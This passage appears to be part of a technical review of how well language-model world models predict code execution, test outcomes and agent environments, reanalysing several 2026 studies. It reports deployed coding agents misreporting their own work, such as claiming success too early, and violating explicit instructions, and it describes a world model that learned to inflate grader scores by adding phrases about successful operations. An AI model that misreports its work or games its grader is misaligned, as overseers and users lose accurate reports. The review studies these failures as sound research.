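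Each copy would then write and repair programs under three conditions: answering directly, writing its own trace first, and receiving a real trace.

If training on correct and mismatched traces improved the results equally, the gain would come only from the traces' format. If the copy trained on correct traces did better only when it wrote a trace first, it would have the skill but not use it in ordinary answers. If no copy did better even when given a real trace, either the task would not need the information in the trace or the models would be unable to use it. Asking the models a few questions about the values in the trace would distinguish those two cases.

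The researchers could also leave some library functions out of all the training traces and then test the model on programs that use them. If the gain disappeared on those programs, it would show that trace training helps only with operations the traces covered.

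## Tests on real software: resource use, patches, other languages and outdated traces

A model that simulates a short function can usually read everything that affects the result. In a real project, one unit test may run code from many files, and a detail in any of them can decide whether it passes. Researchers have only begun to test predictions on such projects, and have mostly scored a model's final answer instead of its traces.

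### Will the test pass?

Bogomolov and Zharov (2026), in *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, gave 12 models 435 cases built from SWE-bench Verified. They ran each project's tests before and after the accepted repair, so the same test could fail on one version and pass on the other. Using only the source code, the models had to predict each test's outcome, the type of any exception, the peak memory, the run time, and the methods and lines that used the most memory and time.

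Each prompt contained up to 500,000 characters of code, including every function the test would execute. An agent wouldn't normally know in advance which functions those are, so the models had an easier task than they would in practice.

| Model | Failing tests identified (%) | Correct when predicting failure (%) | Average error in memory (factor) | Average error in run time (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
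| GPT-5.5 | 73.5 | 98.7 | 5 | 5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 49.5 | 77.3 | 6 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.5 | 82.1 | 7 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.5 | 95.9 | 4 | 4 |
| CWM | 21.0 | 63.6 | 10 | 65 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.5 | 83.3 | 5 | 20 |

The factors in the last two columns are converted from errors on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 10 means the estimate was typically ten times too high or too low.

Bogomolov and Zharov compare the models only with one another, but their scores also allow a comparison with simple baselines. The percentages fit a set of 200 failing and 235 passing tests. Always answering "pass" on such a set would be right 54% of the time, compared with about 58% for CWM and about 87% for GPT-5.5. Bogomolov and Zharov rank the models by F1, which combines the first two columns of the table into one score. Always answering "fail" would earn an F1 of 0.63, higher than any model except GPT-5.5.

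Most of the models predicted that far too many tests would pass. Bogomolov and Zharov suggest that the models rely on what names and comments indicate the code should do and give too little weight to what it does. Memorization could also contribute. These are popular open-source projects, so the models have probably seen the repaired code, which passes the tests, in training.

The low scores don't apply to all models, since the share of failing tests identified tripled between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

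### Memory, run time and busy code

The models also underestimated how much tests differ from one another. When one test used ten times as much memory as another, CWM's estimate was only about 1.5 times as high, and GPT-5.5's about 6 times. Bogomolov and Zharov also say that the models overestimate almost everything, often by a factor of ten or more. This doesn't follow from the fitted lines for memory, since GPT-5.4's line, for example, is above the true value only for tests that need less than about 31 kilobytes.

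Part of CWM's error in predicting run time comes from 247 cases in which it output 0 milliseconds instead of an estimate, with a note that it couldn't calculate the time precisely. Bogomolov and Zharov replaced each zero with 0.01 milliseconds so that they could score it.

Finding the busiest code was harder still. Models included the method that took the most time in their first five guesses in at most 17% of cases, and CWM did so in 7%. At best, about a third of the methods a model listed had run at all. The models also poorly ranked the methods and lines they did find. Putting each list in the correct order raised the ranking scores by about half for methods and doubled them for lines.

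Bogomolov and Zharov call this behavior "brittle" without defining the word. Their examples are the bias toward passing, the compressed estimates, the methods that never ran, and a tendency to give suspicious numbers, such as Qwen3-30B's frequent answer of 12345 milliseconds. Brittleness usually means that a small change in the input causes a large change in the answer. They didn't test that, so their findings are better described as systematic error.

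They conclude that CWM's skill at generating and reasoning about code doesn't carry over to this kind of prediction, and note that it trailed Qwen3-30B, a model of similar size, in most of the tests. But it did much better than Qwen3-30B at predicting test outcomes, the task closest to its training. Meta's traces contain no timings or memory use, so CWM had little chance to learn to predict either.

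The format also handicapped CWM, which does best when it writes out each step but here could give only two to four sentences of explanation. Assuming about four characters per token, the longest prompts would nearly fill its context, leaving too little room for a trace.

*CWM* reports that the model still solves 65.8% of SWE-bench Verified when given extra computation for each issue, but on that benchmark it can run the tests instead of predicting their results.

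### Judging patches without running them

Prediction could still save work when an agent has many candidate patches to compare. *World Models as Execution Simulators for Automated Program Repair* (ICLR workshop, 2026) describes WorldRepair, which uses CWM to help repair performance bugs, meaning code that gives the right answer but wastes time or memory. WorldRepair proposes a patch, has CWM simulate applying it and running the tests, and uses the predicted result to propose and rank further patches.

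WorldRepair ranked the right patch first 77.8% of the time on 12,847 performance improvements from 1,847 Python repositories. Its simulated test results matched real ones in 91.7% of cases, and it reduced the resources used to run tests by 72.1% compared with testing every patch.

These results aren't directly comparable with CWM's much lower 58% on the SWE-bench tests, because the tasks differ. A performance patch should leave a program's output unchanged, so most candidates may pass their tests. If 90% do, always predicting "pass" would be right 90% of the time. By contrast, the test cases that Bogomolov and Zharov used were almost evenly split between passing and failing. Ranking is also easier than estimating a run time. A model may correctly rank a patch that removes a loop as faster without predicting how many milliseconds the loop takes.

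WorldRepair had a false discovery rate of 4.9%, which normally means that about one in 20 patches it approved was wrong. If the errors are independent, someone who accepted 20 of these patches without testing them would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one bad patch. The paper therefore recommends simulation as a supplement to selective testing. An agent could simulate all the candidates and run the real tests only on the best few, which would keep much of the saving in testing. That saving doesn't account for the computing needed to run a model with 32 billion parameters.

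In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), a model judged a patch to Django, a Python web framework. The patch called `format()`, and the model assumed this was Python's built-in function. But the Django file defines its own `format()`, which behaves differently, so the patch would have crashed. The paper proposes semi-formal reasoning, which requires the model to trace each claim back to the code that supports it. This made the model look up the definition and find the error, though the method works only if the definition is available to read.

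Another approach is to train a model directly on the kind of results it will have to predict, as *SWE-World* (2026) does with recorded sessions of agents working on real software. The model then replaces the containers (sealed copies of each project's environment) in which agents normally run code during training. Such recordings would cover tools and test reports better than traces of single functions do, but they still reflect the agents and software versions that produced them.

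### From Python to C++ and Java

All of CWM's execution traces come from Python, so it may fail on other languages. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested two other models on a related task, judging whether whole programs were correct. Those models wrote no traces, so the results don't show whether line-by-line prediction still works when the language changes.

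Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b wrote solutions to the same contest problems in Python, C++ and Java, then answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each solution was correct. Campos and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy on correct programs with its accuracy on incorrect ones, so guessing would score 50%. Qwen3-Coder scored 73.8% in Python, 63.8% in C++ and 64.4% in Java. The figures for gpt-oss were 62.2%, 57.2% and 65.4%, with Java the highest. The models wrote new programs in each language, so the programs changed along with the notation. Testing a pure observation shift would require faithful translations of the same programs.

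In their main experiment, Campos and colleagues looked for signals that show when such a verdict can be trusted. The simplest is the probability the model gives to its own answer, and another is the output of a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. They trained probes on programs in one language and tested them on programs in another.

They also tried a probe that uses only the part of the model's internal activity that controls the verdict. To find that part, they copied activity recorded while the model processed one program into its processing of another and checked whether the verdict changed to match. A probe limited to this part might ignore details that correlate with correct verdicts in one language but not in another.

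The scores below are the chance that a signal ranks a correct verdict above a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Signal | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| model's own confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| ordinary probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| probe limited to the verdict | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

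The limited probe helped with Qwen3-Coder but not with gpt-oss. Confidence was the most stable signal, but it had little accuracy to lose.

Changing the kind of program lowered performance more than changing the language did. Campos and colleagues trained the probes on contest problems and tested them on BigCodeBench, which contains practical Python tasks that call libraries. For Qwen3-Coder, every trained method scored between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Real software resembles BigCodeBench more than it resembles contest problems, so a signal that works on contest problems can't be trusted on real software without a new test.

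Predicting whether the program itself was correct worked better across both kinds of change, but largely because the probes detected which problems were hard. In one comparison on Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem, before the model wrote any code, scored 0.89, the same as one given the finished program. When the language changed and the probes ranked solutions to the same problem, no method scored above 0.64. An agent could use these predictions to decide which tasks need real tests, but they would be little help in choosing between two patches.

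### Test results from before the last edit

Each edit an agent makes to a program may change what the program does, so test results from before the edit describe the old version and may no longer hold. For someone predicting the program's behavior, such a change is a small dynamics shift.

In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) measured how much outdated test results harm code-repair models. Their "trace" is a short test report that lists the number of tests passed and up to three failures, so it contains much less than an execution trace. The reports came from real runs, and the models didn't have to predict anything.

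In one case, a function should encode text by moving each letter four places along the alphabet, but the original program moved it 12. After the fix, a 7-billion-parameter model received the old version's failure report as if it described the new one. The model changed the 4 back to 12 in all five attempts.

Gao and colleagues repeated this kind of test on 27 short Python tasks. They started from a correct program each time, attached different reports and asked the model to revise the program or leave it alone. With five attempts per task, each condition had 135 attempts:

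| Report attached to a correct program | Programs broken by the 7B model | Programs broken by the 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| current | 5 | 4 |
| outdated | 12 | 34 |
| none available | 0 | 10 |
| irrelevant text of the same length | 2 | 17 |

For the 14-billion-parameter model, the share of programs broken rose from 3.0% with current reports to 25.2% with outdated ones. The claim that outdated traces cause a 22-point loss comes from this increase, which measures damage to programs that were already correct. It doesn't mean that agents repair 22% fewer bugs.

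The 14B model broke 12.6% of the programs even when given irrelevant text, so almost 10 of the 22 points separating outdated from current reports don't depend on the report being outdated. A current report shows that all the visible tests pass, which gives the model a good reason to leave the code alone, and the other conditions don't provide that reason. After correction for multiple comparisons, the 22-point difference was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 37 points, but the remaining gap between outdated reports and irrelevant text was not.

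The smaller model's results were weaker. All its failures came from four tasks. In its five failures with current reports, the model said it was done, but its replies contained no code. Gao and colleagues did not test models larger than 14 billion parameters this way, so the size of the effect in the strongest current agents is unknown.

### Running the program again

The obvious remedy is to run the tests again after every edit. Gao and colleagues make this a rule that software can enforce. Each report carries a fingerprint computed from the exact code it describes. If the code has changed since, the system must get a new report before the model may revise anything. The system also tests each new version before accepting it and keeps the last version that passed.

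Checking the fingerprint would block every revision based on an outdated report, but it wouldn't necessarily improve repairs. Gao and colleagues tested all the rules together with the 7B model in 540 repair sessions, half with the rules and half without. With the rules, the number of correct programs that ended up broken fell from 13 to 0 out of 135, but the number of faulty programs repaired also fell, from 100 to 93 out of 135. The rules did not meet the study's preset standard for success. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of fresh results.

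In a further analysis of recorded sessions, requiring fresh test results reduced the share of sessions that ended with an accepted program from 76.9% to 38.4%. The share probably fell by half because half of the sessions had used outdated reports or none at all. The drop likely overstates the effect on a working system, which would run the tests again instead of giving up.

Gao and colleagues also tested the rules with four models on 24 bugs from real projects and found no significant effect. The test had little chance of detecting one, because at most 12 of each model's 288 sessions ended with an accepted repair.

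Running real tests takes time and computation, and someone has to maintain a working environment for every project. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task in 7,745 recorded agent sessions. They then had three agents repair 200 SWE-bench issues with different limits on running code. For the two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, a ban on running project code lowered the success rate by only 1.25 percentage points, or about five repairs in 400, a difference that could be due to chance. For Claude Code, the ban cut token use by 56–62% and time by about half.

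This is consistent with outdated reports being harmful, because the commercial agents finished 54–66% of their tasks with a single edit and so had few chances to be misled by old results. A current result doesn't guarantee a correct repair either. Between 81% and 100% of the commercial agents' failed repairs had passed the tests the agents ran themselves before failing the official ones, so running the same tests again would not have revealed the errors.

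Execution helps only a little on these benchmarks, which also limits what a world model could add, as in the experiments on self-simulation. A model could simulate the tests again after each edit, which would keep the results up to date without running anything, but it would still make prediction errors. Actually running the tests avoids both outdated results and prediction errors for the tests that are run. Prediction is therefore most useful when a run is long or risky, because avoiding even one execution is then valuable.

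### Evidence from deployed agents

Benchmarks can't measure how often wrong predictions cause trouble in everyday work. The largest study of real use, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software repositories. It used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and 16,118 remained after filtering.

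In 11.6% of these episodes, the agent misread the code, the state of the system or its technical behavior. This category is the closest to a failed world model, but it also includes agents that didn't read the right file. In 22.6%, the agent misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early. It may have predicted that the code would work, or it may have made the claim without considering whether it would. The most common complaint, at 38.3%, was that the agent had violated an explicit instruction, which usually has little to do with predicting an environment.

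Some agents refused to use an available AI model because their knowledge was out of date. This is a real failure caused by a changed environment, but Tang and colleagues don't report how often it happened. Their method also misses wrong predictions that the agent corrected itself or that the developer fixed without comment.

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, to find where agents go wrong. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7 and was past recovery by about step 12, but half showed no outward sign of failure until about step 16. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the errors to what the agent knew or believed rather than to the environment. A wrong prediction could produce this pattern, but so could a misread instruction or missing knowledge.

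Neither study isolates the world model as the cause of failure. To do that, researchers could have an agent record the output it expects before each command and compare that with the actual output. They could then return to the same point in the session, correct the prediction and let the agent continue. If the agent succeeded more often than when restarted there without the correction, the wrong prediction would be at least part of the cause.

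## Simulated households, shops and tools: new layouts, new agents and open-ended worlds

Because text games and simulated websites can be reset repeatedly, researchers can fairly easily test whether wrong predictions spoil an agent's plans. They can let an agent act inside a world model and then replay the same actions in the real environment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with seven agents in *From Word to World*, using world models that predict what happens in a household, a laboratory or a shop.

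### From single steps to whole sessions

The tests covered five environments. ALFWorld is the household game with the closed drawers. SciWorld simulates a building with simple physics and chemistry, where an agent might have to measure the melting point of tin. TextWorld generates text adventures, WebShop is the online shop, and StableToolBench is a collection of online services that answer structured requests.

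To produce training data, GPT-4o played 40,000 sessions in each of the three games and 70,000 in WebShop. Li and colleagues kept both failed and successful sessions, and added 160,000 single requests with their answers from StableToolBench. They then fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the environment's next reply and whether the task was complete.

The consistency ratio measures whole sessions by dividing the success rate on replay by the agent's success rate when it acts directly in the real environment. A ratio of 1 means the agent succeeds as often with a simulated environment as with the real one.

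These are the results for the Qwen world model, with success rates averaged over the seven agents:

| Environment | Next reply exactly right (%) | Success in the real environment (%) | Success inside the world model (%) | Success on replay (%) | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9 | 61.5 | 58.2 | 59.2 | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.6 | 45.4 | 42.1 | 41.1 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 91.6 | 0.92 |
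| WebShop | 79.1 | 30.2 | 21.8 | 20.1 | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 48.9 | single requests only | | | |

Sessions went better than the accuracy on single replies would suggest. At 79% accuracy per reply, only about 19% of seven-step purchases in WebShop would succeed (0.79⁷) if every wrong reply ruined a session and errors were independent. Many errors evidently don't affect the agent's plan. In one TextWorld game, the response to examining a door was "it is what it is, a wooden door", while the world model's output was that the door looked well-built, but an agent would do the same thing next in either case.

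The consistency ratio misses an important kind of error, though, because it ignores the world model's own prediction of success. In SciWorld, the Qwen model predicted success in 46% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's sessions, but 58% succeeded on replay. An agent that used this model to check its plans would have rejected some good ones.

### New layouts and new rooms

New room types and layouts barely affected the results. Li and colleagues tested the ALFWorld models on new layouts of familiar room types, then on room types and layouts that were both absent from training. In the second test, the agents completed 54.0% of the tasks inside the Qwen model and 56.6% in the real game. The Qwen model's consistency ratio was 0.96, the same as in the main test, and the Llama model's fell only from 0.98 to 0.94.

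The rules of the game didn't change, so this was coverage shift, and a model that had only memorized where things are should have done much worse. But the models had a big advantage because their prompt described the full starting state, including objects the agent couldn't see. For example, one prompt lists cabinet 3 as closed with a mug inside. To predict what an agent will find there, the model only has to look up the cabinet and apply a familiar rule.

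Li and colleagues included these lists because without them even a person couldn't predict what is in a closed drawer. Including them is reasonable for generating practice sessions, since a developer can make up the starting state. An agent in an unfamiliar house has no such list, and the test doesn't show how well the models would predict without one.

Even the lists can be incomplete. In a SciWorld example from Li and colleagues, the agent needs tin from around the kitchen, but the kitchen's entry repeats the description of the bathroom. The world model would have to predict what is in the kitchen without a description of it.

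### A catalog the model has to invent

A shop is harder to describe in advance. When an agent searches WebShop for pajamas, the shop returns products with their titles, codes and prices. The world model has no access to the catalog, so it must reproduce memorized products or generate fictional ones. The Qwen model's average ratio of 0.67 is also somewhat high, because it divides one average success rate by another, which gives more weight to agents that succeed often. The plain average of the seven agents' ratios is 0.59.

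One request in StableToolBench was for Japanese banks' SWIFT codes, which identify banks in international payments. The real service listed codes such as AEONJPJTXXX. The world model had learned what a reply looks like but not the facts in it, so it returned four banks in the correct format with false codes such as 01234567 and 12345678.

Accuracy improved slowly with more data. It leveled off after about 20,000 sessions in the three games and about 70,000 in WebShop, and was still improving at 160,000 examples in StableToolBench. Larger models helped most in WebShop and StableToolBench, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters was enough to capture the main rules of the games.

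When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's consistency ratio in WebShop rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. They report this result only for GPT-4o, in one sentence and without a table, so it needs repeating with other agents. But it is plausible, because after a search the agent mostly chooses a size and color and clicks the right buttons, and these steps follow fixed rules.

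The drawback is that the simulation then depends on the real shop for its search results. That defeats the purpose if searching is the slow or expensive part, but not if the aim is to avoid a mistaken purchase. In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues describe a related remedy, a training method called SPA. It lets a model act in the real environment and replaces any states the model invents with the real observations, so the model doesn't learn from its own mistakes.

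### Agents that behave differently

TextWorld has the clearest evidence that a new agent can make a world model's predictions less reliable, because almost every agent can win the real games. GPT-4o-mini won 97% of them. It appeared to win every game inside the Qwen world model, but only 69% of those sessions succeeded when replayed in the real games. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the same world model and succeeded on every replay.

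Li and colleagues' explanation, that weaker agents make poor choices, can't be complete. An agent can be good at a game and still play it in a way that a particular world model predicts badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash won every real game, yet only 76% of its sessions in the Qwen world model succeeded on replay, compared with 93% in the Llama world model.

Li and colleagues also overstate how well the strong agents did. They write that the ratios of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude "reliably exceed 90%", but this is true in only about half of the 24 combinations of agent, environment and world model. In WebShop, GPT-5's ratio was about 60% with both world models.

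### Ratios that depend on a few successes

The lowest ratio in the Qwen model's results is 0.16, for GPT-4o-mini in WebShop. It looks dramatic, but it is also one of the least certain. If an agent succeeds at a rate p over n games, the standard error of its success rate, as a share of that rate, is

√((1 − p) / (np))

With 200 games, the standard error is about 6% of the value for a success rate of 60%, but 28% for a success rate of 6%. The consistency ratio divides one success rate by another. If their errors are independent, the ratio's standard error is about 8% of its value when both rates are near 60%, and 40% when both are near 6%.

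GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 5.99% of its real WebShop sessions and 0.97% of its replays. With at most 200 games, these percentages fit 10 successes in 167 games and 1 in 103. One more success on replay would have doubled the ratio of replay to real success rates to 0.32. With the Llama model, the same agent's ratio was 0, so GPT-4o-mini probably loses a lot in the simulated shop. The counts are too small to tell whether it loses half of its successes or nearly all.

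The tests in unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms show how large the noise can be. GPT-4o-mini's ratio there was 1.32 with the Qwen world model and 0.66 with the Llama one, but the percentages are consistent with eight successes in 150 games with Qwen and four with Llama. That difference is too small to show that one world model helps the agent and the other hurts it.

### Training on four agents instead of one

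If unfamiliar behavior causes the errors, training on more kinds of behavior should help. Li and colleagues tested this in SciWorld by training one world model on 4,000 sessions from GPT-4o and another on 1,000 sessions each from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. They then tried both with these four agents and with four others:

| Agent | In the mixed training data? | Ratio, GPT-4o data only | Ratio, mixed data |
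|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | yes | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4-turbo | no | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The main evidence for the remedy is the rise in GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. Its percentages are consistent with 12 successful replays out of 195 with the first world model and 20 with the second. Claude's ratio fell from 0.87 to 0.75, even though the mixed data included its own sessions. Each change is about one and a half standard errors, so chance could explain either one, and it would be inconsistent to accept the improvement but dismiss the decline.

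The average gain for the four unfamiliar agents also depends on how the average is calculated. Li and colleagues took the plain average of the four agents' ratios and report that it rose from 0.83 to 0.91. Under the method they used for the averages in their main results, it rose only from 0.90 to 0.91, because the agents' average success on replay hardly changed (33.3% and 33.7%).

Training on mixed data also changed the direction of the world model's errors, which may matter more to anyone who uses the model as a check. With GPT-4o's data alone, the model underestimated how often the four unfamiliar agents would succeed, predicting success in 26% of their sessions when 33% succeeded on replay. With mixed data, it predicted success in 43% when 34% succeeded, and overestimating success is the more dangerous mistake before an irreversible action.

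Varied data is still a sensible remedy, but this experiment is too small to show how much variety helps, and its mixed data came only from capable agents. Adding sessions from weak agents, or from agents that deliberately try unusual actions, would test the remedy more directly.

### Checking the same purchase too often

Using the world model can itself take an agent outside the training data. Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout in WebShop and varied the limit on the number of these checks. All seven agents did better with checks than without them. GPT-4-turbo gained the most, completing 17.7% of tasks without checks and 33.3% with up to two, but it completed only 25.6% with up to 50. GPT-5 and Claude also did best with a few checks and lost most of their gains when the limit was 50.

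Li and colleagues think that repeated checks make a session unlike the recorded ones, in which a shopper might buy something after seven steps. Each time the model predicts failure, the prediction becomes part of the session's history and the agent goes on shopping. After many failed checks, the agent starts to choose different actions, and the world model has to predict their results from an unfamiliar history.

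They didn't test this explanation separately. A simpler one is that extra checks give an agent more chances to find a mistake in the world model. Suppose the model wrongly approves 10% of bad purchases. An agent that proposes ten different bad purchases then has a 65% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even if the model's error rate never changes.

The decline could also be partly chance, because the standard error of the difference between 33.3% and 25.6% is at least 4.5 points with 200 games or fewer. GPT-4o, whose sessions the world model was built to imitate, kept improving up to 50 checks, from 29.4% to 36.7%. This fits the idea that familiar behavior protects an agent, but it is only one case. Researchers could separate the explanations by removing the failed checks from the history before each new prediction. If performance recovered, the unfamiliar history would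 be the cause.

### The same events in new words

All the shifts so far involve new states or new actions. In *WorldLLM*, Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025) tested an observation shift by rewording the messages of a text game. In the game, water turns a seed into a plant, a small baby animal needs one plant to grow up, and a large one needs two. They changed "You are standing on the water" to "The water is beneath you", and reworded the other messages in similar ways.

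They compared two ways of improving a small language model, Phi-3-mini. One was ordinary fine-tuning on recorded events. The other left the model as it was and put written rules about the game in its prompt. A second copy of Phi-3-mini proposed the rules, and Levy and colleagues scored each set of rules H by how probable it made the recorded events:

score(H) = Σ log P(s′ | s, a, H)

A new set with a higher score always replaced the old one. To make the search less likely to get stuck, a lower-scoring set sometimes replaced it too, but this was less likely the larger the drop in score. Meanwhile, a separate agent explored the game and earned rewards for finding events that the model predicted badly.

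Levy and colleagues expected written rules to cope better with changes, since a rule like "water makes seeds grow" doesn't depend on the wording of a message. They counted a prediction as correct if the right outcome was among the model's top three. Each pair of figures gives the accuracy with the original wording and then with the new wording:

| Event | Test examples | No training (%) | Written rules (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
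|---|---|---|---|---|
| moving to an object | 120 | 82 → 28 | 100 → 43 | 100 → 88 |
| holding one object | 20 | 100 → 85 | 67 → 30 | 100 → 24 |
| holding two objects | 7 | 0 → 0 | 34 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| growing a plant | 12 | 0 → 0 | 74 → 0 | 100 → 7 |
| growing a small animal | 6 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 100 → 21 |
| growing a large animal | 3 | 0 → 0 | 29 → 0 | 100 → 67 |

Both methods failed badly. The fine-tuned model had been perfect, but with the new wording it predicted plant growth correctly only 7% of the time. It also did much worse at predicting the pickup of a single object than the model with no training. The written rules didn't help with any of the harder events. The 67% for large animals means little because it comes from three test examples and varied widely between training runs.

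The rules probably failed because the model had copied examples of events into many of them, along with the old wording. Levy and colleagues, who found this copying, suggest that a more capable model, or a preference for shorter rules, might produce more general ones. Phi-3-mini was small even for its time, so the result is weak evidence about the rules a current model could write. But it is a warning that putting knowledge into words doesn't automatically make it independent of the wording.

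If only the wording has changed, a simpler remedy may work. Ordinary software or a language model could translate the new messages into the old format before they reach the world model. Another option is to train the world model on several wordings of each event. Levy and colleagues did not test either approach.

### Seven kinds of environment in one model

The studies above used small models and a few environments, so far more data and variety might remove these failures. The largest test of this idea is *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, June 2026), which trained language models with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. The training data were more than 10 million recorded sessions from Unix terminals, software projects, web search, tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Android phones, websites and desktop computers.

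The models first learned from the recordings and from texts on subjects such as law and medicine. They then learned to reason about the next observation before predicting it. In the final stage, which used reinforcement learning, a language model scored their predictions on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness, and some predictions also had to pass automatic checks.

Zuo and colleagues tested the models on 2,170 observations from nine established agent benchmarks and kept the sources of the training and test data separate. GPT-5.2 scored each prediction against the real observation. It required exact agreement where the result was fully determined, such as the contents of a file, but accepted any plausible value for things like timestamps. The scores run from 0 to 100 and aren't percentages of correct answers:

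| Environment | 35B before training | 35B after | 397B before training | 397B after | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 26.0 | 36.7 | 30.8 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Terminal | 46.1 | 54.0 | 55.3 | 57.7 | 53.7 |
| Software projects | 47.6 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 68.5 | 66.3 |
| MCP tools | 57.9 | 64.8 | 68.3 | 68.2 | 70.1 |
| Average of all seven | 47.7 | 56.4 | 54.7 | 58.7 | 58.3 |

Training on environments helped more than increasing model size. After this training, the 35B model scored higher on average than a model with 11 times as many parameters that had not received it. The larger trained model scored only 2.3 points higher than the trained 35B model and half a point higher than GPT-5.4, a general model without this training.

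Web search remained by far the hardest environment, as the WebShop results suggested it would, and no model scored above 38 on it. Search results depend on changing facts from outside the session, whereas a terminal's output often follows from commands and files the model has already seen. Factual accuracy was also the weakest of the five qualities throughout reinforcement learning. Scale and variety raised the search score, but it stayed well below the scores for the other environments.

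It is harder to say whether they reduce the effect of a shift. The benchmark contains only held-out sources, so it doesn't show how much worse the models do on them than on familiar ones. The test also gave the models the real history before every prediction. This is a form of teacher forcing, so it doesn't show whether errors build up in a rollout, which was the main question in *From Word to World*.

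The trained models had a further advantage, because reinforcement learning rewarded the same five qualities that the benchmark scores. Zuo and colleagues found that their models learned to get higher scores by adding phrases about how successfully an operation had gone. The researchers took several steps to prevent this, including the automatic checks, and report that a separate set of rule-based tests supports their main results.

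Zuo and colleagues tested transfer between environments directly. They took a 35B model with no world-model training and trained it with reinforcement learning on terminal sessions alone. Its terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose by 11.5 points on software projects, 11.8 on search and 5.0 on MCP tools, although the reinforcement learning included none of these.

They conclude that the model learned general knowledge about how environments respond to actions. That may be true for software projects, which have a lot in common with terminals. It is less convincing for search, because terminal sessions contain few facts about the web. The gains also appeared within the first ten training steps, so the model may simply have learned to play the part of an environment and give the kind of reply that scores well. Comparing scores for factual accuracy alone before and after training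 would help settle this.

### Practice in simulated environments

A simulator with wrong facts can still be useful for training, as long as the agent learns skills from it rather than facts. Li and colleagues found early evidence of this when they trained one small agent on 1,000 successful sessions from the real SciWorld and another on 1,000 from the world model. The two agents did about equally well. Results in WebShop were similar, even though the world model's own output determined which simulated sessions counted as successes.

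Zuo and colleagues went further and used their trained world model to simulate a platform that was absent from its training data. The platform, OpenClaw, is an open-source agent that handles everyday digital work such as email, scheduling and files. From a small number of real sessions, they generated 4,000 simulated tasks and trained a 35B agent on them. The agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on one real test of such work and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model, was the simulator instead, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8. The trained world model was therefore useful on an unfamiliar platform, and the quality of the simulator affected how well the agent performed.

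Each simulated task came with a description of the starting state, including the installed applications, files and accounts. Zuo and colleagues call state "the bottleneck" because the simulation gets worse without enough detail. Detail also mattered for the ALFWorld models, which did well in new rooms when given a full list of what was in them. For a terminal, the description can include the versions of installed programs, which could also help with updates if the model has learned what each version does.

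In a test with MCP tools, plain simulation barely helped. The agent's score fell from 32.4 to 31.5 on the Tool Decathlon benchmark and rose from 21.5 to 24.6 on MCPMark. When the simulator also received detailed instructions, the scores rose to 36.1 and 33.8. The instructions described the state the task should end in and told the simulator to introduce errors and withhold some results, so the gain could come from more accurate simulation, harder practice or both.

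For web search, Zuo and colleagues avoided the problem of false facts by building 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of several hundred consistent entries, such as a ranking of smartphones in 2029. Because the worlds are fictional, the simulator can't contradict reality and the agent can't answer from memory. After the 35B agent practiced in these worlds, its score on a real search benchmark rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent that practiced with a live search engine reached 45.6 over the same early part of training.

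Training in the simulator also taught the agent to open more pages, about 4.0 per task instead of 2.5, because the simulator's search results were designed to leave out full answers. The agent trained with the live search engine learned that the results often contained enough information, and it went down to 1.5 pages. The extra reading seems to have helped on this benchmark, which asks for large tables of facts. On simpler questions, it would be wasted effort, a habit learned from a simulator that behaves differently from the real search engine.

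Learning to predict observations can also improve an agent without a separate simulator. Zuo and colleagues trained a 35B model only to predict observations, then tested it as an agent. It improved on all seven benchmarks, including from 64.5% to 67.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9 to 11 points on three benchmarks from outside the training environments. On terminal tasks, the predictions it made in its reasoning about what would happen next were right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%.

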